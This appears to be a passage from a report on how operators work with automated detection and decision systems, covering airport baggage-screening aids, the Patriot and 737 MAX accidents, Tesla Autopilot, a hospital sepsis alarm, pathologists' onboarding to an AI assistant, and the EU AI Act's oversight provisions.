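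Bruno Faviero, a co-founder of a company that develops baggage-screening software, describes the transition in stages in Uniting Aviation's *Artificial intelligence*. The software starts by flagging items for a screener who still looks at every image. Next, it looks for certain items while the screener looks for the others and checks its output. He says that in one country the software looked for lighters, which appeared in a tenth of bags, and saved screeners several seconds an image. Later it clears some bags automatically. Finally, it sends a person only the uncertain cases, which he puts at under 5 per cent of bags, and handles the rest without human review.

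Smiths Detection and SeeTrue make the two products on ECAC's list, and both say their approved systems allow alarm-only viewing. Approval shows that the software met a standard, but it doesn't show how well screeners perform with it. An independent assessment summarised in the EU Global Threats programme's *AI-powered Weapons Detection in X-ray and CT Scanning Systems* (2026) found that makers' claims about such software have been difficult to verify.

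The table shows who searches for what under each arrangement. It leaves out other security checks, which may cover some of the gaps.

| Arrangement | Software searches for | Person searches for | No one searches for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detection software | Nothing | Everything on the list, in every image | Nothing on the list |
| Explosives software, person views every image | Explosives | Everything on the list, including explosives the software missed | Nothing on the list |
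| Wider target set, person views every image | Explosives and the other items it has learned | Everything on the list, including the software's misses | Nothing on the list |
| Wider target set, person views alarms only | The same | Items in images that raised an alarm | Items outside the target set in bags without an alarm |

Adding targets to the software does not reduce what screeners must look for, as long as they still see every image and have instructions to search all of it. They look for items the software has never learned, and may notice something odd that is on no list. If the airport shows them only the images that raise an alarm, nobody does this for the other bags unless the airport assigns the task, for example by having people view a random sample of the images without alarms.

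Point FWD considers automatic clearing suitable only once the software can detect every category of threat. Meeting that condition depends partly on whose list of threats the airport uses. According to Passenger Terminal Today, the Dutch authority said one product had met both the European standard and additional national detection requirements. A screener who has read the European standard may therefore not know everything the software at a particular airport had to detect.

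### Screeners with an explosives aid

Two experiments with airport screeners show how people divide their attention when a machine looks for only some of the targets. In both, the screeners looked for explosives, guns and knives, while a simulated aid looked only for explosives. The researchers did not retrain the aid, so neither experiment shows how screeners adapt to new targets.

In *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022) analysed results from 98 screeners. One group worked without the decision aid and two worked with it, one of them on a harder version of the task. The aid caught 75 per cent of explosives and raised false alarms on 9 per cent, or slightly more, of images with no prohibited item. The researchers told screeners the aid's hit and false-alarm rates and gave them 56 practice images with feedback.

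The screeners used the aid poorly even though they knew those rates. They ignored 42 per cent of true alarms in the easier version and 54 per cent in the harder one. When the aid missed an explosive, they also missed it in 60 per cent of cases in the easier version and 82 per cent in the harder one. Screeners with the aid found roughly half of the explosives in the easier version and two in five in the harder one, while the aid alone found three in four. In the easier version, screeners still did better with the aid than without it. The harder version had no unaided group, so the experiment can't show whether the aid helped there.

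The screeners had some reason to doubt the alarms, since only 12 of the 46 they saw were true. But a missed explosive is far worse than an unnecessary search. If it is even 100 times worse, Meyer and Kuchar's formula gives a β of about 0.03. A screener should then overrule the alarm only if the image is more than 30 times more likely to come from a harmless bag than from one with explosives. It would be simpler to send every alarmed bag for a further search, as Huegli and colleagues recommend. Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, also concluded that airports should consider this. Screeners would no longer have to make a judgement they make badly, but would still do the rest of the search.

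In the 2022 experiment, the aid made no difference to how well screeners found guns and knives. But no image containing a gun or knife had an alarm on it, so the experiment couldn't have detected harm from an alarm that drew attention to the wrong place. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025) tested for this harm with 99 screeners in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*. Three groups each used an aid that caught 75 per cent of explosives and raised 32 wrong alarms. For one group, every wrong alarm was on an image with no prohibited item. For another, every wrong alarm was a miscue, an alarm on something harmless when a gun or knife was elsewhere in the image. For the third, half the wrong alarms were of each kind.

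Screeners in the two groups with miscues missed more knives, a difference of about 8 per cent across the groups. Earlier studies had found that software helped radiologists less when it marked the wrong place, but in those studies the person and the software were looking for the same thing. Here, an alarm about one kind of target interfered with the search for another. Distraction by the frame may not fully explain the effect, because the mixed group saw half as many miscues as the group that saw only miscues, yet the researchers detected no difference between the two in how many knives they found.

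The researchers had also told these screeners the machine's hit and false-alarm rates and explained that an alarm could be a miscue, though not how often. The screeners recognised most wrong alarms but still missed more knives. The explanation may still have helped, because there was no uninformed group to compare them with. But a screener who knows that an alarm may be wrong can still forget to search the rest of the image after dismissing it.

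*Science Security* (2025), the newsletter of the Swiss screening research centre CASRA, recommends that airports instruct screeners to inspect the whole image after an alarm. Point FWD instead expects screeners to save time by concentrating on the region the software marks. If screeners are still responsible for finding some prohibited items themselves, this shorter inspection leaves part of their job undone, so the saving is real only if the software reliably covers the rest of the image.

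The 2025 screeners were much better at finding explosives than those in 2022. Every group found between 90 and 93 per cent of them, although the aid again caught only 75 per cent. Even if the screeners accepted every true alarm, they must have found about ten of the 16 explosives that raised none. They would have missed these if they had seen only the images with alarms. In 2022, screeners found fewer than half of the explosives that the aid missed. How much an airport loses by having people view only alarms therefore depends on how many targets the machine misses and how good people are at finding those targets. An airport would have to measure both before making the change, because the laboratory figures come from artificial sets of images in which targets were far more common than at a real checkpoint.

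### Settling the new division of work

A recycling plant can change its targets during a shift, while an airport has more time to prepare. Ortyl, a chief engineer at the screening equipment maker Leidos, explains in *AI-Based Algorithms Elevate Airport Security Screening* that makers can update detection software as threats change, subject to regulatory approval. Ortyl also calls for structured procedures for updating models. Those procedures need to cover the human operators as well as the software. Before a retrained machine goes into use, somebody has to determine which targets the makers have added, which old ones it now detects less well, who will look for everything else, and what skills those people must keep.

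When a target is added, the operator needs to know how often the machine finds it and which examples it misses. A sorter cannot tell from a label such as "now detects cartons" whether 20 cartons or 60 will come down the belt. The machine may also be least reliable at detecting the newest targets. The EU Global Threats programme reports that developers have trouble obtaining enough training images of objects that rarely appear in baggage. A screener who hears only that the software has learned to detect a rare object might stop looking for it too soon.

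Finding out which old targets the machine now handles worse requires testing each one separately, on the same examples before and after retraining. A combined score can hide the loss, as when the robot picked 65 more objects but missed 15 more bottles. The result is most useful to a sorter if it shows which kind of bottle the robot now misses.

To see who covers what the machine doesn't, a manager can list every target and note who looks for it when the machine raises an alarm and who looks when there is no alarm. The list should include targets the machine misses and things people handle without being told to. For example, a hand sorter picking cartons may also remove a needle, and that task may not be in the robot's specification. If the plant moves the sorter to another belt once the robot has learned to pick cartons, nobody may be left to remove needles.

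The skills people must keep depend on what they have to do when the machine misses something or stops working. If the robot in the example breaks down, all 400 objects reach a sorter who has become used to 50. A screener who has viewed only alarms for a year may have to go back to searching every image. Bainbridge had already warned that automation leaves people with the difficult cases and less practice at handling them.

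Simpson, who directs training at Smiths Detection, describes the same problem at airports in *Improving Security Training Through Real-World Image Interpretation*. She writes that screeners increasingly act only when the software is uncertain, with long periods of low engagement between difficult decisions, and warns that poor design could leave their performance "quietly eroded". This is a notable concession because her company sells alarm-only viewing, but her summary includes no measurements of lost skill.

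Screeners who view fewer images get less practice at finding targets. Huegli and colleagues report that airports insert images of prohibited items into the normal flow and carry out covert tests, which raises the share of bags with a target to about 2 to 4 per cent. At 3 per cent, a screener who views 1,000 images meets 30 targets, while one who views only 50 would meet one or two. To give theSecond screener 30 inserted targets, the airport would have to make them three in every eight images, which would teach the screener to expect targets far too often. Most of the practice would therefore have to happen outside live screening. It should include images without alarms and items that the software can't detect, or screeners will practise only the part of the job that the software already helps them with.

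An airport could measure the loss of skill by testing screeners without software before the change and every few months afterwards. It would need to give the same tests to similar screeners who still view every image. Without that comparison, it couldn't tell whether a fall in scores came from harder test images or the departure of experienced staff, or whether screeners with steady scores would have improved if they had kept searching every bag.

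## Accident reports in which a design assumption failed

Regular tests can reveal a screener's loss of skill before it does any harm, whereas accident investigators work backwards from harm that has already happened. They can obtain records that experimenters rarely see, such as cockpit recordings, safety analyses and the orders a crew had received. Their reports are good evidence of how a designer's assumption can surprise an operator, but weaker evidence of whether telling the operator about it would have prevented the accident.

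### Patriot batteries among friendly aircraft

Patriot is the US Army's main air and missile defence system. Its radar tracks an object, its computer classifies it, and its launchers fire an interceptor. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and, eleven days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

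Hawley, an engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, recalls in *Patriot Wars* (2017) asking one of the contractor's engineers where the automatic mode's firing logic came from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, an early-1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. No friendly aircraft fly at that height, and commanders in a nuclear war would accept a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is crowded and objects are easier to confuse.

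The Army first told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to manage every step of an engagement. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war, but no shootings, and afterward the Army had great confidence in the system.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days in 2003, compared with some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. It judged that Patriot's largely automatic protocol, and training that taught operators to trust the software, would suit a heavy missile attack but were a poor match for these conditions.

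The batteries mistakenly shot down two aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000. They engaged only nine real missiles, so those two mistakes made up 18 per cent of all engagements. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the batteries had engaged them all, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 per cent. Designers expecting a mass attack could reasonably tell operators to trust the machine, but this was no longer good advice when targets were rare.

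### The Tornado

A Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew's display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot computer's criteria for identifying such missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available around the world. The Tornado met those criteria as it began its descent. The British board of inquiry thought that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

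The classification also depended on the aircraft failing to identify itself. Identification friend or foe (IFF) is a radio system that challenges an aircraft and waits for a coded reply. The battery sent an encrypted challenge and got no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the cockpit did not show. All coalition aircraft over Iraq also used an unencrypted code, but the battery did not have it loaded. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

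The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had focused on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's path changed.

The Tornado's crew were also operators, and they had no warning that their IFF had failed. They had a procedure for returning without IFF but could follow it only if they knew about the fault. As with the "wheels up" light in Moses and Shamo's example, a working IFF and a failed one looked the same from the cockpit. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure and a check of each aircraft's IFF after take-off.

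### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they had crews leave the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. In Hawley's account, radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. The director meant for them to prepare, but a ready launcher in automatic mode fires at once, and one did. There was no missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker picked up the F/A-18 instead.

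The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The new safeguard, which had been in use for less than two weeks, therefore relied on another design assumption, that whoever gave the order would remember what "ready" did in each mode.

Some details of the shooting are still uncertain. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, described the system as misclassifying the aircraft itself rather than following a false track. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed in these incidents.

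### Who knew about the misclassifications

A series of operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified aircraft, according to Hawley's 2007 Army laboratory report, but developers did not fully correct the problem, and the information never reached operator training or written procedures. Hawley adds that if anyone did inform the users, the users did little about it. CBS-11 News (2004) reported that a Patriot unit in Jordan had seen similar false targets in the months before the war, and that nobody had alerted other operators or the pilots flying overhead. This is a news report, not an official finding, but it is consistent with Hawley's account.

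Hawley traces the problem to a shift in the role of Patriot crews, who went from controlling the weapon to supervising it as upgrades added automation over 25 years. Designers paid little explicit attention to which functions this left for people, or whether people could perform them. The Army also cut training after 1991 and put less experienced crews at the controls. An Army board criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and a crew that has practised only the routine has no way to discover that it rests on an assumption.

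Investigators disagreed about what was to blame. US Central Command found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had followed procedures and the rules of engagement and had not been negligent (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). It attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder, while the British board listed the transponder as one of eight groups of contributory factors. In the F/A-18 case, a military investigation pointed to the Patriot operators, according to a Washington Post report preserved in the AI Incident Database. Ding (2024) points to an earlier disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the malfunction.

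The proposed remedies also differ. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control. Hawley accepts that crews need better training, but he doubts that people can reliably supervise a system like this, since they have to stay alert through hours of inactivity and then understand a situation within a minute. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

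After the second shooting, the Air Force allowed Patriot batteries to fire only with its specific permission. Crews often have too little time to ask before a ballistic missile hits, so this rule largely took Patriot out of the war, though by luck no more missiles came.

### Pilots and the 737 MAX

The design assumption that failed in the Boeing 737 MAX was about the pilots. The aircraft has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the stabiliser on the tail to bring the nose down.

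As first delivered, MCAS could act on a high reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. It worked only in manual flight with the flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel, but if the high reading persisted, it moved the nose down again five seconds later.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a faulty reading from the left sensor set off MCAS soon after take-off.

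The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined what Boeing had expected pilots to do. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four assumptions:

- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement and could counter it with the normal controls.
- Doing so would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- They would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
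- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing followed Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance that allowed manufacturers to assume a pilot response time of three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

These assumptions also affected the design. Boeing rated unwanted MCAS activation as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determines how much protection the equipment, procedures and training must provide. If pilots respond more slowly than Boeing assumed when it set the rating, the aircraft has too little protection.

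Boeing tested pilots in a simulator, but the tests left out the other effects of a sensor failure. Engineers moved the simulated stabiliser as MCAS would have, without simulating a cause. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and saw the nose drop. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced warnings that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots then had several possible emergencies to diagnose, and more than one checklist seemed to apply.

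The Lion Air crew also knew less than the test pilots about what might be happening. According to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*, the head of Indonesia's accident investigation committee (KNKT) said that neither the flight manual nor crew training had included information about MCAS. The Jakarta Post's *Boeing jet design flaw led to Lion Air JT610 crash* (2019) reported that the committee concluded this omission made it harder for crews to respond. The committee also found that Boeing had not correctly developed an indicator of the sensor error, so crews could not report the error and maintenance staff had less chance of finding the miscalibrated sensor.

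### Three crews with the same fault

The Lion Air aircraft had flown with the same fault on its previous flight, under a different crew. The pilots on that flight noticed that it kept trimming itself nose-down. The captain flipped the two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. When he turned them back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut the motor out again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the warnings he had seen.

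On the next flight, the crew repeatedly countered MCAS. At one point they extended the flaps for almost two minutes. MCAS could not operate with the flaps out, but the crew had no information about MCAS from which they could have known this. When they retracted the flaps, the automatic movements resumed and occurred more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully counter the last few.

A pilot who knew that MCAS existed, and that it ran only with the flaps up, could have treated those two minutes of inactivity as a clue and left the flaps out. But the earlier crew managed without that knowledge by using a general procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which all three crews could in principle have followed.

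After the first accident, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual to describe the effects of a bad sensor reading and instruct pilots to leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian pilots discussed the switches, and the flight data indicate that they used them. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The data suggest that the switches were back on about half a minute before impact. The pilots made two short trim inputs, MCAS moved the nose down once more, and the aircraft dived.

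The three flights are too few for a proper comparison, and they differed in other ways. The two sensors disagreed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flights and by about 59 on the Ethiopian one. The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports. Still, one crew apparently found the right switches and did not survive, although another had survived without knowing about MCAS. Knowing what the machine was doing helped only if the pilots still had the time and strength to act on it.

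The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately accounted for how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reported that the board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what crews had done. The board's recommendations focused more on manufacturers and the FAA than on pilots. It wanted manufacturers to consider every alert a fault could produce, the FAA to develop proper methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and aircraft systems to show crews which action mattered most.

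### Why two fixed machines matter for learning ones

Engineers wrote the rules that Patriot and MCAS followed, and neither system learned from experience. Investigators could therefore identify the Patriot criterion that a descending Tornado had met, or the condition that made MCAS activate repeatedly. A trained classifier has no such written rule, and its developers often can't list all the properties of the training data that must still hold for it to work.

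The two cases are most alike in how the machines changed. Patriot was originally designed to target aircraft. From 1988, upgrades gave it a limited ability to engage ballistic missiles, and these new targets led crews to use an automatic mode that the Army had originally told them to avoid. MCAS first operated only at moderately high speeds. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and had pilots evaluate the change in a simulator, but did not change the hazard rating. In both cases, people changed what the machine did but kept their old assumption about what the operator would do. A firm that retrains a model every few weeks can make the same mistake each time.

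### Cars and hospitals outside their design conditions

One design assumption in driver assistance is the system's operational design domain, the set of roads and conditions its makers designed it for, such as motorways without junctions in clear weather. The camera software in these systems learns from examples, so the makers' choice of domain also affects what they train and test it on.

In May 2016 a Tesla driver died near Williston, Florida, when his car struck a lorry crossing the highway while its Autopilot system was steering and controlling the speed. The NTSB's 2017 report found that Tesla had not designed the system to detect crossing traffic of this kind. Tesla's manual said that Autopilot was for limited-access roads, which this highway was not, but the car let the driver use it there. The investigators also found that the driver could have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

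Unlike the Lion Air crew, this driver could have read the relevant assumption. The NTSB did not consider that enough, and asked carmakers to build systems that limit their use to the conditions they were designed for. After a similar crash in Delray Beach, Florida, in 2019, the NTSB listed Tesla's failure to do this among the contributing causes. Tesla argued that such limits do not apply to a system that a driver must supervise constantly, because the driver decides where to use it. That position depends on the driver knowing those conditions, remembering them and continuing to watch, even after the system has worked for months on roads that don't meet them.

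US regulators moved some way towards the NTSB's view. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks that drivers were paying attention. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration closed its investigation of Autopilot the following April, describing a critical gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. At the same time, it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

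Hospital software can end up outside its design conditions when the patients change, even if it stays in the same hospital. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a program at the University of Michigan's hospital that warned staff when a patient seemed to be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital switched it off in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed the patient population and the program was raising spurious alarms. Fever no longer had the same relationship to bacterial sepsis as in the earlier data.

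The same article sorts the causes of distribution shift into changes in technology, such as new laboratory equipment; in patients or settings, such as an unfamiliar disease; and in people's behaviour, such as a different treatment policy. It says that both the clinicians who use a model and the team that oversees it should watch for these changes. A nurse doesn't need to know how the model works to ask what is different about this month's patients.

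That advice is useful but hard to follow at the bedside, as the nurses showed when they accepted misleading predictions despite the evidence in their charts. The Michigan hospital had two advantages over them. Its staff could notice a pattern as false alarms accumulated over days or weeks, and it had a committee with the authority to turn the program off. A shift that made the program miss patients would have been much harder to notice. Greengrass warns clinicians not to take the absence of an alert as evidence that a patient does not have the disease.

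### Whether knowing would have been enough

The Army's board recommended reprimanding the tactical director on the grounds that there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias. The evidence was available, but so was a lot of other information, and the crew had learned to trust the machine.

Earlier warnings show that the kinds of problem behind these accidents were foreseeable. Patriot's tests had revealed misclassifications before 2003, and exercises had shown that the encrypted IFF performed poorly. Hawley had written a paper in 1992 on the dangers of automating air defence, and an investigator later told him that he had predicted everything that went wrong. A joint FAA and industry study had warned in 2002 that methods for predicting pilots' responses to failures needed improvement. But this record doesn't show that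 anyone could have picked out these warnings at the time from all the others about things that never happened. Hawley says that his field is good at predicting the kinds of error people will make but weak at predicting when or how often.

A fairer test is to ask what each operator could have done with the missing fact, given the time and controls available. Greengrass cites a proposal that distinguishes being able to detect an error from being able to correct it without disproportionate effort. The table applies both conditions to these operators. Its last column lists changes that would have helped even if the operator had never learned the fact.

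| Operator | Missing fact | Could the operator have used it? | Design change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew, Tornado | A descending aircraft could meet the missile criteria | Possibly, by waiting, at some risk to themselves | Tighter criteria for missiles |
| Tornado crew | Their IFF had failed | Yes, they had a procedure for it | A warning in the cockpit |
| Tactical director, F/A-18 | A ready launcher would fire at once | Yes, by not giving the order | A separate command to fire |
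| Lion Air crew, accident flight | MCAS existed and would keep repeating | Probably, since the previous crew had stopped it | Comparison of both sensors |
| Ethiopian crew | Unclear, since they used the right switches | Doubtful once the aircraft was badly out of trim | Comparison of both sensors |
| Driver at Williston | None that the manual left out | Yes, if he had been watching the road | A car that restricts where the system works |
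| Hospital staff | Their patients no longer resembled the earlier data | Yes, over days or weeks | Routine checks on the alarms |

The tactical director's case gives the strongest support for teaching operators about the machine, because knowing one fact would have changed an order. But people forget facts under pressure, and a separate command to fire would have protected a director who forgot. The Tornado's crew also needed only one fact, but it concerned a fault in their aircraft that night, so they could have learned it only from an instrument, not from an instructor.

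The Patriot crew facing the Tornado had a harder choice. Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, but it could have killed them if the track had been a real missile. To choose well, they needed to know not only that the criteria were too broad but also how likely such an alarm was to be false over Kuwait that night, and there is no sign that anyone had worked out that likelihood for them. When there is even less time, a perfectly informed operator can do nothing. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published by Technology and Society (2019), estimates that even someone paying full attention takes about half a second to act on a problem after seeing it, which is part of its case for certifying such machines rather than relying on a person to control them.

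Accident reports also give a distorted sample. One Lion Air crew coped with the fault and landed safely, but investigators studied that flight only because the next crew crashed. If the airline had repaired the sensor that night, the successful flight would probably have left little more than an entry in a maintenance log. Estimating how often pilots can handle such a fault without being told about MCAS would require records of every flight on which it occurred, including those that landed safely.

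Accident reports also cannot establish how much each cause contributed. KNKT listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, including the crew's manual flying, use of checklists and communication, and stressed that it had not ranked them. According to Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, a KNKT investigator told reporters that removing any one of the nine would have prevented the crash. If that is right, better information about MCAS could have saved the aircraft, but so could a correctly calibrated sensor, even if the pilots had known no more than they did.

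## What operators ask to know and what rules say they must be told

Accident investigators find out what an operator didn't know only after the harm is done. Interviewers can ask operators beforehand what they need to know, but operators can request only what they notice is missing. A pilot who has never heard of MCAS won't ask about it. Developers can't always answer the questions operators do ask, and the law doesn't always require them to.

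### What pathologists asked about

Winter and Wilcox (2019) describe in *Hello AI* how they, Carrie Cai and others interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI's predictions about prostate cancer. The pathologists were more interested in the AI's general character than in why it had given a particular answer, and they wanted to know about that character before they started. They asked about its strengths and limits, its medical point of view, and what its makers had designed it to optimise. They compared this with what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they seek. If a colleague tends to grade cancers severely, for example, a pathologist can allow for that.

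Cai, Winter and colleagues (2021), in *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants*, divide the requests into four groups:

- how well the assistant performs, including on cases that people find hard
- what information it uses, such as whether it has the patient's history
- whose judgement supplied the "right" answers in its training, and whether it leans towards severe or lenient grades
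- what its makers optimised, such as catching every tumour or avoiding false alarms.

Performance concerns what the machine can do, but answers to the other requests reveal what its makers assumed. For example, they may leave out the patient's history because they assume that the pathologist will consider it, or tune an assistant to catch every tumour because they assume that someone will reject the false alarms.

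Evidence from other jobs is thinner. Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024), in *Improving Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI and XAI*, interviewed 12 health professionals and four students about an AI that assesses stroke patients' rehabilitation. They wrote that researchers still knew too little about how to introduce such systems to people without technical training. Midwood (2026), in *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, argues that fighter pilots must understand a system's capabilities, limits, current mode, intended actions and confidence. That list resembles the pathologists', but Midwood did not draw it from interviews with pilots.

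Operators' requests for information are also weak evidence that the information would help them. In the experiment with the grid agents, people found the familiar board more helpful, although it tended to hide the damage an update had done. Cai's team later gave pathologists much of what they had asked for, which allows a rough check of whether the information helped.

### What the developers could tell them

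The team began with the usual measures, such as precision (the share of the machine's positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of targets it finds). These didn't help the pathologists decide when to rely on the assistant, partly because the pathologists didn't know their own strengths and weaknesses on each type of case. Operators also need this self-knowledge to use the payoff rule described earlier, because they have to compare the machine's chance of being right with their own.

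Engineers had compared the assistant with general pathologists working alone. It was much better at distinguishing grade group 1, the mildest, from grade group 2, and it could help pathologists avoid grading a group 1 cancer too high. But the pathologists wanted the figures grouped by their own first impression of a case rather than by its true grade.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 biopsies are group 1 and 40 are group 2. A pathologist mistakes 15 of the group 1 biopsies for group 2 and correctly identifies 36 of the group 2 biopsies. Her accuracy is 75 per cent on group 1 and 90 per cent on group 2, but she can't apply either figure to the biopsy in front of her because she doesn't know its true group. She does know which group it looks like to her. She calls 51 biopsies group 2, and 15 of those are really group 1, so she is wrong 29 per cent of the time when she makes that call.

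The team turned its finding into a rule that uses only things the pathologist can see. A pathologist who is undecided between groups 1 and 2, and sees that the assistant has chosen group 1, should consider its suggestion carefully.

Other questions were harder to answer. Pathologists asked how the assistant handled particular kinds of case, such as crushed tissue, but nobody had labelled those cases in the data. Labelling takes experts' time, and the team did it only when the model had stopped improving and they needed to find its errors. The assistant also made mistakes that no pathologist would, such as marking half of a gland as cancerous and the other half as healthy. Individual engineers knew about some of these mistakes, but nobody had compiled a list.

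Developers may also know the answer without realising what the user needs. When the team asked an engineer on another project what a model took as input, the engineer replied "images and metadata". The team learned more by asking what information a doctor would normally consider that the model lacked. The engineer explained that it had no information about how the disease had progressed.

The team also changed the model in response to the questions. Pathologists worried more about missed tumours than false alarms, because a missed tumour would never come to their attention, so the team tuned the model to miss fewer. The team also retrained it on cases that pathologists found tricky. Each improvement is a reason to measure the rule for groups 1 and 2 again.

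Twenty pathologists then graded biopsies with and without the assistant. They read a slide deck at the start and received a short summary each week for eight weeks. Of the 17 who completed a survey afterwards, nine mentioned the rule about groups 1 and 2. Those nine averaged 71 per cent accuracy without the assistant and 78 per cent with it, a gain of seven points. The other eight averaged 69 per cent without it and 72 per cent with it, a gain of three. The difference between the two groups without the assistant could easily be chance.

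Cai and colleagues made this comparison after the fact and don't claim that the rule caused the gain. People who remember a rule may also pay closer attention to the assistant, and every pathologist received the materials, so there was no untaught group. The clearer result is that about half of the pathologists didn't mention the most useful advice, even with weekly reminders. Operators who are given the right information may still not have it in mind when they need it.

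### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on providers, who develop AI systems or market them under their own name, and deployers, the organisations that use them. In the Act, "operator" means only these and other businesses in the supply chain. The nurse or pathologist is instead a person to whom a deployer assigns human oversight. The provisions on what that person should know mostly apply to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and some software for recruitment and credit decisions.

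Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use that are concise, complete, correct and clear. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, and known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. When appropriate, they must also give its performance for particular groups of people and specifications for the input data. They must describe any changes the provider has already planned.

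The Act comes closest to describing design assumptions in its definition of intended purpose, which includes "the specific context and conditions of use" that the provider specifies. The definition appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law. However, a provider can't list assumptions it hasn't noticed.

Article 14(4)(a) requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables its overseers "to properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" and to monitor it for unexpected behaviour. The rest of Article 14(4) covers enabling them to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on a machine, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must do this as far as is "appropriate and proportionate", but the article sets no test of whether any particular overseer understands the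 system.

Article 26 requires a deployer, such as a hospital, to follow the instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If the hospital controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This amounts to a duty to watch for distribution shift, which the hospital can often do better than the provider because it knows its patients.

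Article 4 applies much more widely, to providers and deployers of all AI systems, but lawmakers have weakened it. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced this with a duty to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and added that they don't have to guarantee any individual's level of literacy. Lawmakers explained that a stringent duty didn't suit every organisation and especially burdened small firms.

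The new wording took effect on 27 July 2026. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that Article 26 keeps its more specific duties on competence and training for high-risk systems. But the same amendments postponed the high-risk duties, which according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the Act's only general requirement for operators' knowledge is the weakened Article 4, although other laws, such as those on medical devices, have their own rules on instructions.

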